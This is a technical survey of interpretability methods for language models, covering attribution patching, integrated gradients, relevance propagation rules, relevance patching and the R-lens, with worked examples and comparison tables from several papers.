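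The J-lens makes a similar approximation, but it uses a gradient averaged over many texts instead of the gradient for one text, and applies it to a whole activation instead of the difference between two activations. Activation patching measures the actual effect that attribution patching estimates, so researchers have been able to compare the two and measure how inaccurate a gradient-based estimate can be when the activation changes a lot.

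Suppose the output is tanh(h), a curve that flattens near 1 for large h, and a patch changes h from 3 to 0. The output falls from 0.995 to 0, so the true change is −0.995. The estimate is the slope at 3, which is 0.0099, times the change in h, which is −3. This gives −0.03, which misses 97% of the effect because the starting point is on the flat part of the curve. When the patch instead changes h from 0 to 3, the slope at the starting point is 1 and the estimate is 3, about three times the true change. Nanda considers overestimates less harmful, because a researcher can check the highest-ranked components with real patches but never checks an important component whose estimate is near zero.

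#### Where the estimates fail

Nanda compared the two methods on the John and Mary task. Attribution patching worked well for attention heads and for most layers' outputs, but badly for the residual stream and for the first MLP. In GPT-2 Small, that MLP seems to act as an extension of the embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible input tokens, so the space between two embeddings may be meaningless, in which case the gradient at one embedding poorly predicts the effect of switching to another. Nanda also expected poor results in the early layers of any computation that passes through many layers.

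For the residual stream, Nanda attributed the error to normalisation, whose derivative is zero along the activation's own direction. Replacing the activation (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.87), which has the same length, lowers the first coordinate by 0.5. The gradient predicts no fall, because that part of the change points back along the original vector. Nanda proposed holding the normalisation factor constant during the backward pass, which would give the right answer here.

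Removing the normalisation step may not make attribution patching much more accurate in practice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on versions of GPT-2 Small without normalisation and found that attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate. The other non-linear parts of the model must therefore be enough to cause the errors, at least in a model that has learned to work without normalisation.

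Kramár and colleagues studied attention heads and neurons in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturated attention. An attention weight near 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes in its inputs, just as tanh barely changes near an input of 3, but a full patch may change the weight a lot. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

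The second is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a component raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. A 10% error in the indirect effect turns −0.9 into −0.99, and the estimated total falls to 0.01. Attribution patching badly underestimated one neuron whose direct effect was 12 times the size of its total effect. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This method helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

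Together the two fixes make up AtP\*. In an example with Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the first fix. To check for missed components, the method also patches random groups of low-ranked ones and puts an upper bound on their effects. Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates rank small components, but not how accurate they are for whole activations. They suggest that ordinary patching may be better for whole layers.

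#### Later corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They write the true change for a patch δ = a′ − a as

change in M = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. For a neuron, one could take the curvature from its own activation function. But the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it, and corrections based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse. An early component has more layers after it, so one would expect larger errors there.

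The evidence on how depth affects the accuracy of attribution patching is mixed, though. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. In one model, the effects estimated by attribution patching had no significant correlation with those measured by activation patching (r = 0.09). For most kinds of change to the instructions, attribution patching was reasonably accurate in that model's early layers but increasingly underestimated the effects in later ones.

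Zhang and Wang's correction adds the curvature term, which takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require computing the whole of H. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Alternatively, one can take the gradient halfway between the two activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that midpoint gradients estimated the effect of replacing a whole state well at the layer where the model reads out its answer. For the tanh patch from 3 to 0, the estimates are:

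| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| gradient at 3 | −0.03 |
| gradient at 3 with the curvature term | −0.12 |
| gradient at the midpoint, 1.5 | −0.54 |
| curvature correction in five steps | −0.98 |
| activation patching | −0.995 |

One curvature correction hardly helps, because the curve around 3 is nearly straight as well as nearly flat. The size of the correction is still a useful warning. Zhang and Wang divide it by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. The score here is 3, and a score near or above 1 means the estimate can't be trusted.

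*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses real patches to correct the estimates. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the errors recurred from prompt to prompt. On a single prompt, the method measures a small sample of components exactly and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17–26% compared with using the same compute to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75–79% of the error. These tests covered neurons and attention heads, so they don't show that the method would correct estimates for the residual stream. Relevance patching instead changes the backward pass.

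### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids depending on the slope at one point by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a to a′. The credit for coordinate i is

credit(i) = (a′_i − a_i) × average of ∂f/∂a_i along the path

and the credits add up exactly to f(a′) − f(a). For f = xy and a path from (0, 0) to (2, 5), the gradient at the start is zero, so attribution patching would give both coordinates nothing. Along the path, the slope for x rises from 0 to 5 and averages 2.5, which gives x a credit of 2 × 2.5 = 5. The credit for y is also 5, and together they make up the full change of 10.

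Activation patching measures this total for a single whole activation in one forward pass. Integrated gradients is useful for dividing the total into parts, but it needs a gradient at every step of the path. In Zhang and Wang's tests, it took about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion or more parameters.

Attributions can also add up to the correct total but be divided badly among the input tokens. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) used several methods to rank the input tokens behind a prediction of Llama-3.2 3B, then blanked out the top-ranked tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Integrated gradients did worse than a simple product of input and gradient, with a fall of 0.67 against 1.12 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and 0.58 against 0.77 on a translation test. A likely reason is that the straight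 path used by integrated gradients runs through mixtures of embeddings that never occur in real text, and the gradients there count as much as any others.

#### IG-Lens

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, uses integrated gradients to divide the probability of a predicted token among layers. Direct logit attribution can't do this, because its terms add up to a logit, and the softmax isn't additive. IG-Lens takes the function that the logit lens applies,

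f(h) = probability of the token in softmax(W_U norm(h))

and integrates its gradient along a path that starts from an average activation and passes through the activations of several chosen layers in order. Each layer gets the credit for the stretch of path that ends at it. Since the integral of a gradient depends only on the endpoints, that credit is

credit(layer j) = f(h_j) − f(h_(j−1))

The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, which leaves the final probability minus the starting one.

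In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", splitting the city's name into the tokens "H" and "anoi". The probability of "anoi" rises by 0.025 up to layer 12 of 16, then by 0.015, 0.18, 0.19 and, at the last layer, 0.59. The probability of "capital" rises by 0.96 up to layer 12. The example does not measure the probability at any earlier layer, so this rise could have happened anywhere in the first three-quarters of the model.

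The formula also shows that each credit is the difference between two logit-lens readings. The division is exact, but it covers only what the logit lens can decode. If layer 3 stores useful information in a form the unembedding matrix can't decode, a later layer gets the credit for converting it, and layer 3 gets none. IG-Lens therefore can't correct the undercounting of early layers.

Nguyen acknowledges that IG-Lens leaves out a layer's effects through later blocks. Activation patching is the better choice for measuring a layer's total causal effect, because direct logit attribution, which Nguyen recommends for this purpose, leaves out the same effects. Nguyen's evidence so far is that the contributions add up to the expected total, which follows from the formula. A more informative test would be whether disrupting the layer where IG-Lens places a token's onset lowers the token's probability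 more than disrupting other layers does. The paper proposes this test but reports no results from it.

### Query Lens and the indirect effects of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Its encoder has a direction for detecting each feature, and its decoder has the direction that the feature adds to the sum. Researchers often label a feature by applying the logit lens to its decoder direction, but for early layers this tends to return the same kind of nonsense as for whole activations.

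Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include the feature's indirect effects. If J₁ and J₂ are the Jacobians of two later blocks, a small change v reaches the output as

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The logit lens keeps only v, the direct path. The other terms are the paths through the first block, the second block, and both in turn. With ten layers of two blocks each, there are about a million paths. Query Lens computes the whole product on sample texts and applies the unembedding matrix to the result, much as a J-lens does for a whole activation. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer, the logit lens gives "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and a row of arrowheads, while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests".

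To test such lists, Lee and colleagues strengthened a feature while the model continued neutral openings such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. A lens's score is the share of these tokens that also appear in its own top 25. On Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, they compared the logit lens, a version that includes paths through at most one later block, and the full product.

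| Layer | Logit lens | At most one later block | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 13 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 17 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.161 |
| 22 | 0.183 | 0.176 | 0.156 |

At layer 7, including indirect effects more than quadruples the score, which is good evidence that the direct path misses most of what early features do. The improved score is still only about one correct token in 25. Near the output, the logit lens is best, and adding more paths makes the results worse.

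Lee and colleagues attribute the late-layer result to variation between contexts. They measured how much of the squared length of a feature's response is lost when they average over contexts. The full product lost 89% at layer 7 and 20% at layer 22, so at layer 7 the average response is only about a third as long as a typical single one. The loss at layer 7 supports Ostrow and colleagues' theory that inconsistent responses cancel in the average. But the version limited to one later block lost only 32% at layer 7 and scored no better, so reducing the variation isn't enough to make early features readable.

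The full product also gives each feature one list for all contexts, but most features may not have one consistent effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty, 2026) found few features whose effects followed a single direction. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, more often had structured effects, though usually along several directions. Features for operations that depend on context mostly had diffuse effects. Much of the work in early layers, such as joining word pieces, probably depends on context, so the forest feature may be an unusually easy case.

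For an early feature, it may be more useful to ask which inputs activate it. A second version of Query Lens follows the encoder direction back to the input embeddings and ranks the tokens that would activate the feature most. In GPT-2 Small, its lists contained 39% of the tokens that most strongly activated the features in real sentences, compared with 12% for the better of two logit-lens versions. These scores are highest in the early layers, because few blocks lie between the input and the feature. But these tokens describe what the model has read, so they wouldn't reveal an intermediate concept such as "Mars" that the text never names.

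## Relevance propagation and its changes to the backward pass

Attribution patching often fails because it multiplies a large change in an activation by a slope that is accurate only for small changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead treats the output score as a fixed amount of credit, called relevance, and divides it among the values that produced it. The total relevance must stay the same from one layer to the next, a property called conservation.

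*Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the basic step, which divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a_i is the activation of input i, W_ij its weight to neuron j, and z_j the sum of all the contributions to that neuron, then

R_i = Σ_j (a_i W_ij / z_j) R_j

Suppose one input contributes 6 to a neuron and another contributes −2, so the neuron's value is 4. If the neuron has a relevance of 8, the inputs get 12 and −4, in proportion to their contributions. A bias term also gets a share, which goes no further down the network. The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Inputs that contribute 6 and −5.99 to a neuron with a relevance of 1 would get 600 and −599. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) explains that the ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant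 to the denominator.

In a network made only of linear layers without biases, this procedure gives the same result as gradient × input, which multiplies each activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Linear layers therefore need no special treatment. A transformer's other operations break conservation, and LRP fixes several of them by treating part of the operation as a constant during the backward pass. Software implements this with a stop-gradient, which leaves the forward pass unchanged and sets the gradient through that part to zero.

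### Three rules

RMS normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, r. For the vector (3, 4), r is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54, and the output is (0.85, 1.13). Raising one coordinate also raises r, which shrinks the whole output, so the derivative has two terms:

∂y_i/∂x_j = δ_ij / r − x_i x_j / (n r³)

Here n is the number of coordinates, and δ_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. For (3, 4) the Jacobian is

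| | effect of x₁ | effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| on y₁ | 0.181 | −0.136 |
| on y₂ | −0.136 | 0.102 |

Multiplying this matrix by (3, 4) gives (0, 0), apart from rounding. This is the zero slope that Nanda blamed for attribution patching's errors in the residual stream, and it occurs because doubling the input doesn't change the output. Gradient × input therefore attributes none of the output to the input. The LN-rule, like Nanda's proposed fix, holds r constant, here at 3.54. Each input coordinate then affects only its own output coordinate, with a slope of 1/3.54, and multiplying the input by this slope gives (0.85, 1.13), the true output.

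*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) cites a calculation by Ali and colleagues that an ordinary linearisation of LayerNorm, a similar operation, loses more than 99% of the relevance with typical settings. Ali and colleagues had proposed holding the denominator fixed as a practical remedy. *AttnLRP* derives this rule by expanding the function around the zero vector instead of the actual input.

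SiLU, an activation function in many recent models, multiplies its input z by the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = −1, the sigmoid is 0.27 and the output is −0.27. The slope is 0.07, because raising z also raises the sigmoid, which pushes the output further below zero and offsets most of the direct increase. Gradient × input therefore gives −0.07, about a quarter of the output. The identity rule holds the sigmoid at 0.27 and gives −0.27, the full output. SiLU has only one input, so all the relevance should go to it.

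Multiplication causes the opposite error. For 2 × 3, the slope with respect to the 2 is 3 and the slope with respect to the 3 is 2, so gradient × input assigns 6 to each factor. The total is 12, twice the actual product. The half rule halves both slopes, which reduces each factor's share to 3 and the total to 6.

Such products occur in gated MLPs, the usual kind in recent models. Two linear maps, the gate and the up projection, take the same activation as input. The block applies SiLU to the gate's output, multiplies the result by the up projection's output, and passes the product through a third linear map. Setting the activation to zero removes both factors and lowers a product of 6 by 6, as the half rule predicts. Removing only one factor would also lower the product by 6, but in that case gradient × input would give the correct value and the half rule would give one that is too low. The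 half rule therefore suits the residual stream, where a change reaches both factors, better than the individual branches.

The three rules also depend on one another. A gated MLP block begins with normalisation, so doubling its input activation doesn't change its output, and gradient × input gives the activation zero total credit. If we hold only the normalisation denominator and the sigmoid constant in the backward pass, the total credit is twice the block's output. Adding the half rule makes the credit equal the output exactly, as long as the block has no biases.

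### Attention and AttnLRP

An attention head's output at one position is a weighted sum of value vectors from that position and earlier ones:

o = Σ_k A_k v_k

The weights A_k and the values v_k both depend on the activations. Ali and colleagues hold the weights fixed and pass all the relevance through the values. This conserves relevance but ignores why the model attends to a position. When a head copies "Michael" to the "Jordan" position, "Michael" can get credit for the copied information, but "Jordan" gets none for causing the head to attend to "Michael".

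Achtibat and colleagues' method, AttnLRP, gives the attention weights half of the relevance and passes it back through the softmax that produced them. If the softmax's inputs are x_i, its outputs are s_i, and the relevance of those outputs is R′_i, the inputs get

R_i = x_i (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j)

For inputs of 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input gets 0.27, the second gets nothing, and the remaining 0.73 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues include the bias term because a softmax gives equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so its inputs can't be responsible for the whole output. The next step divides the inputs' relevance equally between the queries and keys, the vectors that the model multiplies to compute those inputs.

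In the researchers' tests on LLaMA 2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, AttnLRP identified influential parts of the input more faithfully than earlier methods, using about as much computation as one backward pass. It also assigns relevance to neurons inside the model, which is an important step towards a readout because a lens needs a coefficient for an internal activation. By switching neurons off or on, the researchers could change an output of "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

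### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put LRP coefficients into attribution patching. Their method, relevance patching, estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with a′ as

change in M ≈ (a′ − a) · ρ

where M is the output score and ρ is the coefficient from the modified backward pass, in place of the gradient. It needs no more passes than attribution patching.

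They tested both methods on the John and Mary task, using 100 pairs of prompts made by swapping the two names. They measured the difference between the two names' logits and compared each method's estimates with the results of real activation patching. The table gives the Pearson correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
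|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
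| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

Relevance patching was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its estimates also looked much closer to the real effects at GPT-2 small's first MLP, one of the places where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated MLPs, so the improvement on these models comes from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. The experiment used both rules together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. It used no special rule for attention in any of the models, which may be why the gains there were usually small.

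The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, are a reason for caution. A correlation of 0.55 means that the estimates account for only about 30% of the variation in the residual stream's real effects. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all exactly ten times the real effects would still score 1. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method gets the total right.

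The second task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. In Pythia-70M, relevance patching found sets of important features about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients, with a tenth of the integration steps. But the evaluation left out the first third of the network, where readouts are worst, because early components often respond to specific words that may not recur in the test prompts.

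Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran the agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the components with the highest scores, replaced the activations of the rest with their averages, and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. Relevance patching beat integrated gradients in almost every setting, including the residual stream, with one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference. This test is better evidence than a correlation because it used the original model with its ordinary non-linear operations. The method's success here is also reassuring about larger models after the weak Qwen2-7B result, although the task is simple.

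### Detached Jacobians

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, uses stop-gradients to rewrite a model's whole computation on one text as a sum of matrix products:

y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

Here y is the model's final vector, x_i is the embedding of input token i, and J⁺_i is what Golden calls a detached Jacobian. To compute it, Golden freezes the normalisation denominators and the attention weights. In a gated MLP, he also freezes the entire SiLU output, so all the credit goes through the up projection. If the SiLU output is 2 and the up projection's output is 3, this assigns all 6 units of credit for their product to the up projection, while the half rule assigns 3 to each.

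On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the detached Jacobians reproduced the final vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic, while the ordinary Jacobians did not reproduce it. Golden showed this for several model families, and a later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports it for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

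The match is exact only for the text that produced the matrices. Golden notes that the matrices would be extremely different even a short distance away in embedding space. In a pilot experiment, Golden took a detached Jacobian from a phrase about the Golden Gate and used it to alter an intermediate layer while Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the". The model then described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. So a matrix from one text can bring that text's subject into another. A lens built from such matrices would need to average over many texts to remove this effect.

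Detached Jacobians did not make early layers readable. Golden decoded the strongest directions at each layer into tokens, but left the early layers out of the tables because their tokens were unintelligible. In middle layers, words such as "bridge" and "exit" appeared, followed by "Golden" in Llama 3.1 8B. The unreadable early layers are not strong evidence against using relevance rules in a lens, because detached Jacobians cover the computation from the input to a layer, while a lens needs the computation from that layer to the output. The tokens also came from a direct decoding much like the logit lens.

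### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graph method also freezes parts of the model so that contributions add up. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a transcoder, which is trained to rebuild their outputs from a small number of active features. For each prompt, it fixed the attention patterns and normalisation denominators and added back the transcoder's errors, so the modified model gave exactly the original output. In the graph, the weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times its effect on the second. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input.

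Fixing the attention patterns, as Ali and colleagues' method also does, leaves out why the model attended to a token. For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the graph showed very little influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected which tokens the model attended to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

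Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the frozen model predicts the effects of real interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. When they changed an activation in both models, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew significantly over further layers. Errors in the size of an effect could be much larger than errors in its direction, possibly because the denominators were fixed.

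This growth in error is a concern for early layers, because their effects have to pass through most of the model. Errors in size might matter less for a word list than for a graph, since the readout's final normalisation removes the overall scale, but the directions also became less accurate with distance. Some of the error comes from the transcoder rather than the frozen parts, so the figures can't be applied directly to LRP.

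### The coefficients are no longer derivatives

A Jacobian gives the effect of a small change, and a relevance coefficient does not. For SiLU at z = −2, where the true slope is −0.09, the identity rule uses 0.12:

| Change in z | True change in output | Gradient | Identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1.9 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| −2 to 0 | +0.24 | −0.18 | +0.24 |
| −2 to 2 | +2.00 | −0.36 | +0.48 |

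The gradient is accurate for the small change but has the wrong sign for the two large ones. The identity rule has the wrong sign for the small change. It is exact for the change to zero because it uses the slope of the straight line from zero to the current point. For the change from −2 to 2, it has the right sign but is about four times too small. This helps explain why relevance patching, which estimates the effects of large replacements, can work better with coefficients that are wrong for small changes.

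Arora and colleagues describe the same calculation as the gradient of a replacement model, in which linear approximations replace the non-linear operations. The coefficients are therefore true derivatives of the replacement model, which gives the same output as the original on that text. This gives the method a clear mathematical basis, but it doesn't show that the replacement responds to changes as the original does.

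Matching the output on one text is a weak requirement. The credits (3, 3), (0, 6) and (6, 0) all add up to the product 2 × 3 = 6. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, matching one output value imposes only one condition on 4,096 coefficients. Conservation can rule out a bad set of rules but can't identify the best one, so researchers have to compare the rules' predictions with the effects of real interventions.

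*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* says that its lens averages relevance coefficients instead of raw gradients, so its top tokens are no longer simply those that a slightly stronger activation would make more likely. The lens still uses the same activations and unembedding matrix, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, and the rules don't create a new output space.

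### Equivalent networks with different credits

Two networks that compute the same function should arguably get the same explanation, a requirement known as implementation invariance. Researchers already knew that LRP could violate it in some networks. At the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, proved that AttnLRP's rule for products does too. Their example is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, with each multiplication dividing its relevance equally:

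| Order of multiplication | Credit for 2 | Credit for 3 | Credit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first order, the 4 gets half of the 24, and the 2 and 3 share the other half. In the second, the 2 gets half. If the network multiplied all three factors in a single step, Achtibat and colleagues' general rule would give each factor 8, and the order would not matter. But attention computes its products in separate steps, with sums and a softmax between them.

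If three factors have a product of 24, setting any one of them to zero lowers the product by 24. Gradient × input gives each factor a credit of 24, which matches the effect of removing it, but the credits add up to 72. When factors multiply, no method can both predict each single removal correctly and satisfy conservation, which requires the credits to add up to the output.

You et al. also trained two small attention networks on images of handwritten digits. The networks had no softmax and shared the same weights, differing only in the order of their matrix multiplications. AttnLRP's credits for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the effects of removing each pixel. Integrated gradients gave both networks identical credits, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the removal effects, so implementation invariance alone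 is not enough to make a method accurate.

#### Skipping the softmax

You et al. then compared AttnLRP with the simpler rule from Ali et al., which holds attention weights fixed and skips the softmax. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, to classify film reviews, and measured how well each method's credits matched the effect of removing each token. Skipping the softmax raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.52 on short reviews (SST), but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on long ones (IMDB), possibly because tokens in longer texts carry more overlapping information.

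They suggest two reasons why the softmax rule causes errors. When attention is evenly spread by default, the rule can distribute relevance over tokens that don't matter. It also uses the slope at the current inputs, which can badly underestimate the effect of removing a token entirely. Most of the improvement came from skipping the softmax in middle and late layers, and they suggest that AttnLRP's full rules can be more useful in earlier ones. These results therefore don't support freezing attention everywhere in a lens for early layers.

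The simple rule did less well in a different test, where the researchers removed tokens cumulatively in order of their credit. AttnLRP did slightly better than it on short reviews and slightly worse on long ones. The result may also not hold for models that write text one token at a time, because BERT is an old model that classifies whole texts.

No one seems to have published a reply to the invariance proof, and researchers still use AttnLRP's rules. In May 2026, for example, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* adopted them without replacing the rule for products.

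The proof is a weaker objection to the rules in relevance patching, which left attention's gradients unchanged. In a gated MLP, the identity rule already holds the sigmoid constant, so only two variable factors remain and their grouping doesn't affect the credits. But the credits do depend on which factors are held constant. Golden's rule passes a change in the up projection through at full strength, while the half rule halves it. If a change passes through the up projections of ten MLPs, the two rules differ by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Two lenses that both conserve relevance could therefore give very different word lists for the same early activation.

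## The R-lens, a Jacobian lens built with relevance propagation

Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda introduced the R-lens on the Alignment Forum in August 2026 to reduce errors that they suspected were building up during backpropagation. The R-lens changes only the backward pass of the J-lens method, averaging relevance coefficients instead of derivatives. This again gives one matrix per layer, R(l), and the readout is softmax(W_U norm(R(l) h)).

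### Changes to the backward pass

In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the R-lens treats the denominator as constant wherever the model normalises the residual stream (the LN-rule). In each gated MLP, it treats the sigmoid inside SiLU as constant (the identity rule) and halves the gradient through each of the two multiplied factors (the half rule). Everything else keeps its ordinary gradient, which for linear layers is also what relevance propagation would give. This includes attention and the extra normalisation that some models apply to queries and keys. Leaving attention unchanged avoids the softmax rule that made attributions worse in BERT, but it doesn't address saturated attention weights, which Kramár and colleagues found to be a common source of error in attribution patching.

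The rules add almost no computation and leave the forward pass unchanged. In *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, Blank and colleagues released an R-lens and a J-lens for each of eight models. Both lenses in a pair are computed from the same 25 texts, excluding the first 4 positions, and measure effects on the second-to-last layer, so any difference between them comes from the gradients.

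Using only 25 texts may still favour the R-lens, because a J-lens needs more texts to fit early layers than late ones. If relevance coefficients vary less from text to text than derivatives do, the R-lens would need fewer texts than the J-lens, and 25 might be enough only for the R-lens. Fitting both lenses on several hundred texts and comparing their early layers would show how much of the gap remains.

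The rules also reduce the weight of the MLPs in the matrix. Suppose a gated MLP unit has a gate value of 1 and an up-projection value of 3, so its output is 2.19.

| | Ordinary slope | R-lens coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| for the gate | 2.78 | 1.10 |
| for the up projection | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The R-lens gives this unit at most half its usual weight, so a path through five such MLPs gets at most about 1/32 of its usual weight. If each of thirty MLPs strengthened a direction by 10%, the J-lens would multiply that direction by about 17. If the R-lens halved each increase to 5%, it would multiply the direction by about 4. This damping may account for much of the improvement, because a few fast-growing directions can obscure everything else in an early J-lens readout.

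A simple way to test that guess would be to fit a J-lens with every MLP gradient halved and nothing else changed. If its early readouts were as clean as the R-lens's, conserving relevance would not be what makes the R-lens work. The result would also matter for the J++-lens, which reuses the relevance rules and which Petrowitsch and colleagues used to search for backdoors.

### Mixture-of-experts models

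A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, has 284 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for any one token. Some of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

For mixture-of-experts models, Blank and colleagues apply the MLP rules to every expert and hold constant the weights the router assigns them. This leaves out how the activation affects which experts the model uses, much as fixing attention patterns leaves out why a head attends to a position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs another change because it passes a matrix between blocks, while other models pass a vector. The coefficients that mix the parts of this matrix depend on the input, and the R-lens holds them constant too.

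The last change multiplies the gradient through the shared expert by a constant. Blank and colleagues tuned this constant for better readouts by trying several values, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* lists 4 as part of the winning combination. The factor doesn't follow from relevance propagation. Under the three MLP and normalisation rules, the credit that passes through a gated MLP already equals its output, so a factor of 4 gives the shared expert four times too much credit and breaks conservation. The J-lens in the comparison had no equivalent setting.

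### Finding known concepts

Blank and colleagues tested the lenses on five kinds of prompt. For each prompt, the model should internally represent a particular word that the prompt doesn't contain.

| Task | Example | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| two-step facts | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | "Mars" |
| other languages | a Spanish sentence that asks for the opposite of "grande" | "small" |
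| association | a passage about someone whom strangers keep photographing | "fame" |
| typos | a sentence about booking a table at a "resturant" | "restaurant" |
| poetry | the first line of a couplet, about a wagging tail in the fog | "dog" |

For the first two tasks, they kept only the questions that the model could answer. They computed pass@10 at every layer and averaged it over the tasks, both for the lower half of the layers and for all of them. A lens gets a higher average if it shows a concept early, whereas the J-lens paper counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer.

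The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model, but it did better on all the others, in the lower half of the layers and overall. The table is based on the assumption that the tests used the eight models with released lenses.

| Model | Type | Rules in the released R-lens | Result against the J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | dense | the three basic rules | no advantage |
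| Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-27B | dense | the three basic rules | better |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | mixture, 3 billion active | basic rules, expert rules, factor of 4 | no advantage |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | mixture, 10 billion active | the three basic rules | better |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mixture, 13 billion active | basic rules, expert rules, factor of 4, frozen mixing coefficients | better, by the largest margin |

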